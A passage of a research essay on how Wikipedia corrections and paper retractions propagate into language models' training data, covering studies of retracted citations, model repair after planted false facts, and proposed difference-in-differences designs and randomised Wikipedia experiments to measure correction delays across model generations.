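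The researchers counted a citation as corrected only if editors removed it or put a visible warning in the article's text. A bot also flags retracted papers in the reference list, and editors tended to correct those citations sooner. If the flag is the only warning, it may never reach a model, because a developer's cleaning tools can strip out references. Editors were slower to correct citations of papers that scientists had cited heavily. Shi and colleagues suggest that such papers may seem too authoritative to challenge.

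Retracted papers also end up in training data. Gracia estimates that peS2o, the scientific part of the Dolma collection, contains about 12,200 papers retracted before December 2022. For 79% of a sample of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

Models that can't search the web rarely identify retracted papers as retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the titles and abstracts of 161 papers that had attracted wide public attention before their retraction. GPT-OSS-120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three identified the same 14 papers, where fewer than one would be expected by chance, so some of the information had evidently reached them in training. Their explanations for the retractions were often wrong.

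The prompt may have made the models look worse than they are. They were told to answer from the title and abstract, and many replied that the supplied text contained no sign of a retraction. On a much larger set of sound papers, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of their usable answers.

### Leaving corrections to retrieval

If training can't deliver a correction, a developer can rely on retrieval instead. In May 2026, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues published *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, which tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five of the most recent. They asked each tool for an overview of the paper's topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the paper had been retracted and why.

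| Tool | Papers with all five answers right | Papers included in overviews or lists without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The three tools made for researchers, in the last three rows, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues write that several of the research tools rely on static databases that may miss recent retractions, while ChatGPT 5 and Claude use broader retrieval. This may explain the difference, but they didn't check it or record which tools searched the web during the test. Search alone is not enough, because Perplexity is built around web search and handled only a third of the papers correctly.

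These scores also measure knowledge of retractions imprecisely. A tool passed the first two requests if it couldn't find the retracted paper, but failed if it called the paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. The researchers collected the answers between June and September 2025, so the scores describe systems that developers have since replaced.

Retrieval is still the most practical way to deliver an urgent correction, as long as the system checks the right record. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking each paper against PubMed's retraction notices or Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, before showing an answer. A developer could run the same check on a training set and remove or label the retracted papers. Museum dates have no comparable registry.

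### Repairing a trained model

A developer who finds a false belief after training can try to edit the weights directly. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which takes a subject, its old answer and a new answer (for example, the museum, 1897 and 1911) and alters the weights that link them. To plant a more detailed story this way, they had to break it into single-sentence claims. Such edits mostly fail to carry over to related tasks, so a repaired model might give the right year when asked but still use the old one when writing a timeline.

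Further training on documents changes more of the model's behaviour, including behaviour the developer wanted to keep. Slocum and colleagues found that their models mentioned the planted subject where it didn't belong. One model, trained on a false account of a drug's approval, brought up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced the problem, and so did starting each planted document with a marker that the model didn't learn to reproduce.

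Tian and Rizoiu studied repair more directly by training models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then continuing training on text that left out the affected countries. The further training didn't remove the falsehoods. The number of prompts on which the models began their answer with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true capitals worked much better when models were asked about them directly than in a game that tested the same knowledge indirectly. In one experiment, models that had first learned false capitals favoured the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons after this training. The researchers then had these models play a game in which the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is among four cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the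 right city 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. It picked the right city 88.4% of the time for models that had received the same corrective training without first learning the falsehoods.

That collapse occurred when the false statements had replaced the true ones. When the models had learned both, which is closer to a disputed fact on the web, accuracy after the repair was 82.7%. The main result comes from three runs of one model, and some other models lost the ability to play even when they had never learned the falsehoods. The result is still a good reason to test a repaired model on tasks that use the fact, though it doesn't show that every repair fails.

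Narrow training can also damage unrelated knowledge. Tian and Rizoiu measured this with MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Their figures imply that Qwen3.5-9B lost about four percentage points after training on true statements about capitals, and nearly eight after training on true statements about the spleen. Training on the false versions lowered the score by only 0.2 to 0.3 points more, so almost all the damage came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods. Few developers would accept a loss that large to correct a single fact, such as a museum's founding year.

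### What developers disclose

Developers of open models publish a lot about how they choose sources, remove duplicates and weight text, but much less about how they handle corrections. The steps they describe apply to whole documents, so none would distinguish a page that gives a date as 1897 from one that gives it as 1911.

The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have not said publicly which Wikipedia revisions they train on, whether they hold back recent edits, how they treat disputed passages or whether they remove retracted papers. Some may take all of these precautions, but outsiders can only test the finished models.

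Gracia proposes that each document in a training set carry a field pointing to its correction or retraction notice. Such notices already exist in machine-readable form for EU law, internet standards and scientific journals. For Wikipedia, a developer could record each page's revision number, which would let anyone look up the exact text the model was trained on and see whether editors had since changed it.

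## Measuring propagation across model generations

Even with published revision numbers, outsiders would have to question a model to find out whether it had learned a correction. Asking each generation of a developer's models the same questions shows when the old answers stop appearing. A comparison group of facts that nobody corrected shows how many answers would have changed anyway.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to follow dated corrections through successive models. Gracia's test of EU law comes closest, because each of its 59 questions has an erroneous version, a corrected version and a date. But it covered only one set of models at one time and had no control questions on passages the EU had never corrected.

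*Beyond Questions* (2026) asked nine successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, for facts about the same 200 entities. A score combining accuracy and coverage rose unevenly from 0.135 to 0.443, mostly because later models covered more facts. These results do not show whether the models had replaced an old version of a fact with a corrected one.

### The register and the panel

A study of corrections needs a register of edits and a panel of models that all face the same test.

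1. Keep a dated register. For each edit, record the page, the revision number, the old and new wording, the source cited and any later revert.
2. Choose corrections to settled past facts. A founding year that was wrong for a decade qualifies. A new museum director doesn't, because news of the appointment could teach a model the name without Wikipedia.
3. Match each correction with an unchanged claim of the same kind, on a page with similar traffic, and choose a plausible rival answer for it.
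4. Put the same questions to every generation, with retrieval off, using many wordings for each fact.
5. Code each answer as old, new, both, neither or a refusal.
6. Record the last generation that gives the old answer and the first that gives the new one.

If an open training corpus is available, investigators should also match on the number of passages that name both the subject and the answer, because this count is a better guide than page traffic.

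An unchanged, correct claim is an imperfect control because newer models tend to be more accurate, which pushes their answers towards a corrected fact but away from the false alternative to a claim that was already true. A better control is an error that editors fixed only after the later model's training text was collected. The register supplies these controls as it grows, since a correction made this year can serve as a control for a model whose training text ended last year.

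Some partial registers already exist. Gracia extracted 5,673 EU corrections, each made to only the French, Italian or English version of a law. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,709 changes to recommendations in successive versions of medical guidelines. Most of the guideline changes fail the second step, because medical advice changes with new evidence, which journals and hospitals also report.

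The medical study is more useful as a guide to classifying answers. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully adopted it in only 77.9%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, mixed old and new guidance in 4.5% of its answers. These models had the update in the prompt, so the results don't measure what they learned in training. But they show that counting every answer that mentions the new version as a success would overstate how often models adopt it.

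The investigator should keep the questions private until the study ends, because a later model could learn the corrected answers from a published list. Gracia recorded the plan for each step in advance and stored a cryptographic fingerprint of the files in the Bitcoin blockchain. Storing a register's fingerprint in the same way would prove that the register existed on a given date without revealing its contents.

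### The difference-in-differences estimate

For each fact, the investigator records whether a model favours the new version, or for a control, the rival answer. If *T* is the share of corrected facts for which it does and *C* is the share of controls, the effect is:

effect = (*T* after − *T* before) − (*C* after − *C* before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a register has 200 corrected facts and 200 controls, and that the earlier model gave the old answer to all 400. In the later model, 58% of the corrected facts and 6% of the controls have flipped:

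effect = (58% − 0%) − (6% − 0%) = 52 percentage points

The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance, is:

√(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200) = √0.0015 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44 to 60 points. Of the 116 corrected facts that flipped, about 12 would probably have done so without a correction.

The calculation assumes that, without the corrections, both groups would have changed by the same amount. An investigator can check this by comparing two older model generations, both trained before any of the corrections. If the groups changed by different amounts between those two models, the matching has failed.

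Some flips are noise. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, ran one model twice under identical conditions and got a different result in 8 of 284 cases (2.8%). Chen, Zaharia and Zou found similar rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for OpenAI models, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A 6% flip rate among the controls could therefore be mostly noise. Testing each model twice would measure this noise, and averaging over more wordings would reduce it.

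The standard error of 3.9 points is also calculated as if the facts were independent. If the 200 corrections came from 50 pages, with four on each, one stale copy of a page could keep a model from picking up any of its four corrections. If facts on the same page had a correlation of 0.3, and the controls were grouped the same way, the variance would be multiplied by 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 and the standard error would rise to about 5.3 points. In Gracia's test, accounting for the five models answering the same questions widened the interval around the 45% figure for erroneous answers from 36–54% to 31–60%.

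### Estimating when half the corrections have arrived

A correction reaches the models between the last generation that gives the old answer and the first that gives the new one. The simplest case is a batch of corrections that editors made in the same month. This table extends the invented example to three generations.

| Months from correction to release | Corrected facts flipped | Controls flipped | Difference |
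|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 2% | 20 points |
| 20 | 41% | 4% | 37 points |
| 30 | 58% | 6% | 52 points |

The difference passes 50 points between the second and third models. If corrections arrived at a steady rate between them, half had arrived after:

20 + 10 × (50 − 37) ÷ (52 − 37) ≈ 29 months

Ignoring the controls would give an estimate of about 25 months. The data only supports a range of 20 to 30 months, which an investigator should report alongside the estimate.

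Real corrections have different dates, so each has its own range of possible arrival times. Methods for interval-censored data, which medical researchers use when they know only that a disease began between two check-ups, can estimate the arrival curve from these ranges. These methods also include the 84 corrections that haven't arrived yet. Averaging only the 116 that have arrived would make the delay look too short, because all of them took 30 months or less. A correction newer than a model's training text can't have reached the model through training, so its absence should not count as a failure.

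The measured delay also depends on whether it ends at a model's release or its training cutoff. The delay to release is how long users wait for a model that could reflect the change. Using the cutoff instead comes closer to measuring how quickly the training text changes, but that date is often uncertain.

A change in a model's answer may not last into the next generation. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to make one-word choices, such as naming a dance, and measured how unusual each model's choices were. For DeepSeek's models, the score doubled from 1.61 in one version to 3.23 in a later one, then fell below 1.9 in the next generation. The first two versions' most common answers differed in 40 of 96 categories. Free choices are probably less stable than factual answers, but it would still be safer to count a correction as adopted only when two successive generations give the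 new answer, and to report returns to the old answer separately.

### Why reverted false edits need their own count

Counting reverted false edits together with corrections would make corrections seem less effective than they are. A correction usually stays on the page and should reach more models over time, but most reverted false edits are on the page too briefly to reach a snapshot.

If 200 false edits each stood for three days, a monthly snapshot would contain about 20 of them. If a model learned five of those 20, it would give the false answer for only 2.5% of the 200, less than the 6% of controls that flipped anyway. To see the effect, the investigator would have to check the snapshot and analyze only the 20 edits it contained. Even then, the estimated effect would be 19 percentage points with a standard error of about 10.

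False edits can also help to show whether models learned a correction from the corrected page. A better model may get a corrected date from any good source, but it is much less likely to give a false date that stood on one page for three days unless it learned the date from that page. If models reproduce collected false edits about as often as corrections of similar exposure, they probably learned both from the edited pages. If they reproduce only the corrections, other sources or general improvement may explain much of the effect. The investigator should also record when a false answer disappears, since a later generation trained on a clean snapshot should drop it.

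### Confounds in closed models

The difference-in-differences formula removes changes that affect both groups equally. Several likely causes of error don't.

Copies on other websites can confound estimates of how a Wikipedia correction affects later models. If a newspaper prints a museum's correct founding year in the same week that an editor fixes the Wikipedia page, the estimate includes the newspaper's influence. Saved copies in a web archive can show when other sites changed. Without them, the estimate combines the effect of the Wikipedia correction with the effects of changes elsewhere.

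A model with hidden search can give a corrected fact that it did not learn in training. In *AusClinBench*, live web search raised all ten models tested to between 84% and 95% accuracy, even though some questions were designed so that the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign. Search would mostly return the new version of a corrected fact and the unchanged version of a control, so the formula would count the whole effect of hidden search as an effect of training.

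Changes in post-training can also affect the two groups differently. A developer may train a new assistant to say that sources disagree, and the assistant is more likely to say this about a fact that has two published versions. Researchers can detect this effect by using separate codes for "both" and "neither", and can largely avoid it by testing the base model if the developer releases one.

Models also become unavailable. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a repeated audit of four models. By the second round, three were no longer available under the same name or through the same route. Google also replaced the model behind the name gemini-3.7-flash between two later rounds, and documented the change. The only practical solution is to run the full set of questions soon after each release and keep every reply, because the older models may be unavailable by the time a new question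 is added.

Providers make other replacements without announcing them. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots the same questions every day. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2026, but on six days in September it gave August 2026. On those days its comments averaged 82.5 words instead of 71.0, and its ratings also changed. A model's report of its own cutoff is unreliable, but the simultaneous changes suggest that a different model or configuration was running under the same name.

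*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found similar jumps in models without web access. GPT-4o's answers shifted at the start of October 2024, when the name "GPT-4o" began to point to a newer version. Several Claude and GPT models had shifted together on 3 September. When models from different developers change on the same day, the cause could be the test or the models. Investigators can check the test by running an open-weight model locally in every round, because its weights can't have changed.

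Uncertainty about a model's training cutoff matters most for corrections made shortly before that date. The training data may also contain a copy of Wikipedia that is years older than the news articles. The investigator can leave out corrections made near the announced cutoff, then repeat the calculation with earlier assumed cutoffs to see whether the conclusion holds.

### Answers inherited from earlier models

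Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. If an older model writes from a passage in front of it, as when Olmo 3's developers generated questions about Wikipedia, it will mostly repeat the year in the passage. If it writes from memory, it may put an old error into the new training data even after every website has corrected that error.

The baseline in which a model copies the frequencies in its training text shows how much this could delay a correction. Let *h* be the share of text about the fact that the previous generation wrote from memory, *q* the share of the remaining text that gives the new version, and *p* the probability that the previous generation gave to the new version:

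next *p* = (1 − *h*) × *q* + *h* × *p*

If *h* is 30% and *q* is 90% (both invented values), and the first model gives the new version no probability, the next three generations give it 63%, 82% and 88%. Without inherited text, the second model would give it 90%. In this baseline, inheritance delays a correction but doesn't block it, provided the rest of the text has changed.

It is hard to show that a model inherited an error from an earlier model, because the error usually survives on websites too. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to a glitch in AI training data and called it a "digital fossil". A nonsense phrase is easy to trace because two writers are unlikely to invent it independently. But a new model that uses it may have learned it from published papers rather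 than from an earlier model.

A better tracer would be an error that originated in one model. Suppose an older model wrongly gives 1904 as the year the Tarn Street Museum opened, and no website gave that year before the model's release. If its successor also answers 1904, and other developers' models don't, the successor may have learned the error from text the older model generated. Testing both models with questions about invented museums would show whether they just tend to guess 1904.

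### What open models can resolve

If the training text is public, an investigator can count the copies of each version, look for documents that an older model wrote, and check which Wikipedia snapshot the developer used. The developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model from anyone who has downloaded it.

Checkpoints saved during training help separate the effects of different training stages. Van Adrichem and colleagues used OLMo 2's checkpoints to find when its assistants learned to state the current year consistently. The assistants learned this in the first step of post-training, which made them about ten times as confident in the year they gave. Later steps had little further effect. The same comparison could show whether an assistant learned a corrected date from the main training text or from post-training.

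The LMEnt suite, which Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, allows much finer measurement. It has roughly 4,000 checkpoints and a record of the entities in each training step, so an investigator could compare the checkpoints just before and after a model trains on a passage about, for example, a museum. The model also trains on about 33 million tokens of other text between checkpoints, so the effect of a single passage would rarely be clear, but an average over hundreds of facts might show one.

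The LMEnt models all learned from the same text, so they aren't successive generations. Researchers could create a second generation by training the same models on a Wikipedia snapshot from a year later, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Web copies, inherited text and post-training could not explain any difference between the two generations. But models this small know few rare facts, so the register would be limited to facts that Wikipedia mentions often.

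### Randomised experiments on Wikipedia

Training data can't show why editors corrected one page and not another. A new book may have given them the right date, and the book may also have influenced the model. If researchers choose at random which pages to change and which to leave unchanged, sources like the book can't systematically favour either group of pages. No such experiment seems to have measured the effect on language models, and volunteers chose the pages for the animal welfare edits that Brazilek and colleagues studied. Three experiments have measured the effect on people.

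The best-known experiment is Thompson and Hanley's *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017, last revised 2019). They paid doctoral students $100 per article for 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics missing from Wikipedia. After grouping articles that had the same author and similar topics, they uploaded about half, chosen at random within each group, in January 2015 and held back the rest as controls. They needed the text of both sets because they wanted to see whether later scientific papers used the articles' words.

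Thompson and Hanley compared each article with chemistry papers that Elsevier published in the six months before the upload and in a six-month period starting three months after it. They measured similarity on a scale from 0% to 100%, giving rarer words more weight. The average similarity was about 1.48% before the upload. It then fell by 0.026 percentage points for the held-back articles, as chemists moved on to other topics, but rose slightly for the uploaded ones. The difference in differences was 0.033 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.010.

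That is only about 2% of the starting similarity, but it is an average over many papers, most of them on unrelated subjects. The effect was concentrated in the papers closest to each article's topic. From this, Thompson and Hanley roughly estimated that each Wikipedia article influenced 250 papers to some extent. The effect was strongest in the papers' introductions and absent from their abstracts.

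Papers cited in the new Wikipedia articles that were uploaded received about 91% more citations than papers cited in the held-back articles in two statistical models, but the difference was not significant in a third, simpler model. A second round with 45 econometrics articles attracted too few readers to test for an effect, while the chemistry articles got more than 30 times as many views.

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to Irish courts. The researchers matched 154 Supreme Court decisions in pairs, law students and staff summarized them, and one summary from each pair went onto Wikipedia. Judges cited the decisions with Wikipedia articles 23% more often than their matched counterparts, though the evidence for this overall effect was weak (*p* = 0.07 to 0.12). In the High Court, which has the heaviest workload, citations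 rose by 66%, a highly significant result. There was no effect in the higher courts.

In *Wikipedia Matters*, Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues (2020) randomly chose two of four Wikipedia language editions for each of 60 Spanish cities, and added about two paragraphs and a photograph to the city's page in each chosen edition. Hotel stays by tourists from the matching countries rose by about 9% in the tourist season, and by about 33% where the page had been very short. Some of the additional tourists probably switched from other cities.

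None of these results can be converted into an estimate of the effect on a model, because people read the pages and decided what to use, while a training run processes whatever text the developer collected. The experiments show that randomized edits to Wikipedia can reveal effects elsewhere, and that a few dozen to a few hundred pages can be enough. They also suggest an indirect route into models, because the scientific papers that Wikipedia influenced may end up in training data too.

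### Could researchers do the same with models?

Researchers could collect true, useful facts missing from Wikipedia, add a random half and test successive models on all of them. If later models correctly answered 6% of the questions about facts that weren't added, researchers would need about 150 facts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 480 in each group. Facts from a printed archive would be less likely to appear elsewhere, but they might be too obscure for any model to learn from one page. The experiment should therefore include topics with different amounts of existing coverage.

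Researchers should never add false statements to a reference page, because readers would see them and a snapshot could preserve them. Each added fact should have a good source and improve the page for readers, whether or not any model learns it.

Researchers who add text to Wikipedia as an experiment need the editors' consent, even if the text is true and useful. Hinnosaar and colleagues added material mostly translated from Spanish Wikipedia, where editors had already accepted it. About four months later, 93% of the text was still on the German, French and Italian editions, but all of it was gone from the Dutch edition within 24 hours. Researchers should describe the experiment to each language community beforehand, identify the accounts involved, limit the number of edits to what volunteers can check and stop if editors object. Openness is especially important because such an experiment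 comes close to coordinated steering.

Another problem is that holding back corrections to create a control group would leave readers with known errors, whereas holding back a new chemistry article leaves them no worse off. Where volunteers already have a backlog of errors to fix, researchers could randomise the order of the corrections. This would add no delay beyond the existing backlog, and volunteers could still fix urgent errors, such as a wrong drug dose, first. The method would work best with an open developer who announces in advance which Wikipedia snapshot it will use, since half the corrections would need to be made before the snapshot date and the rest after it.
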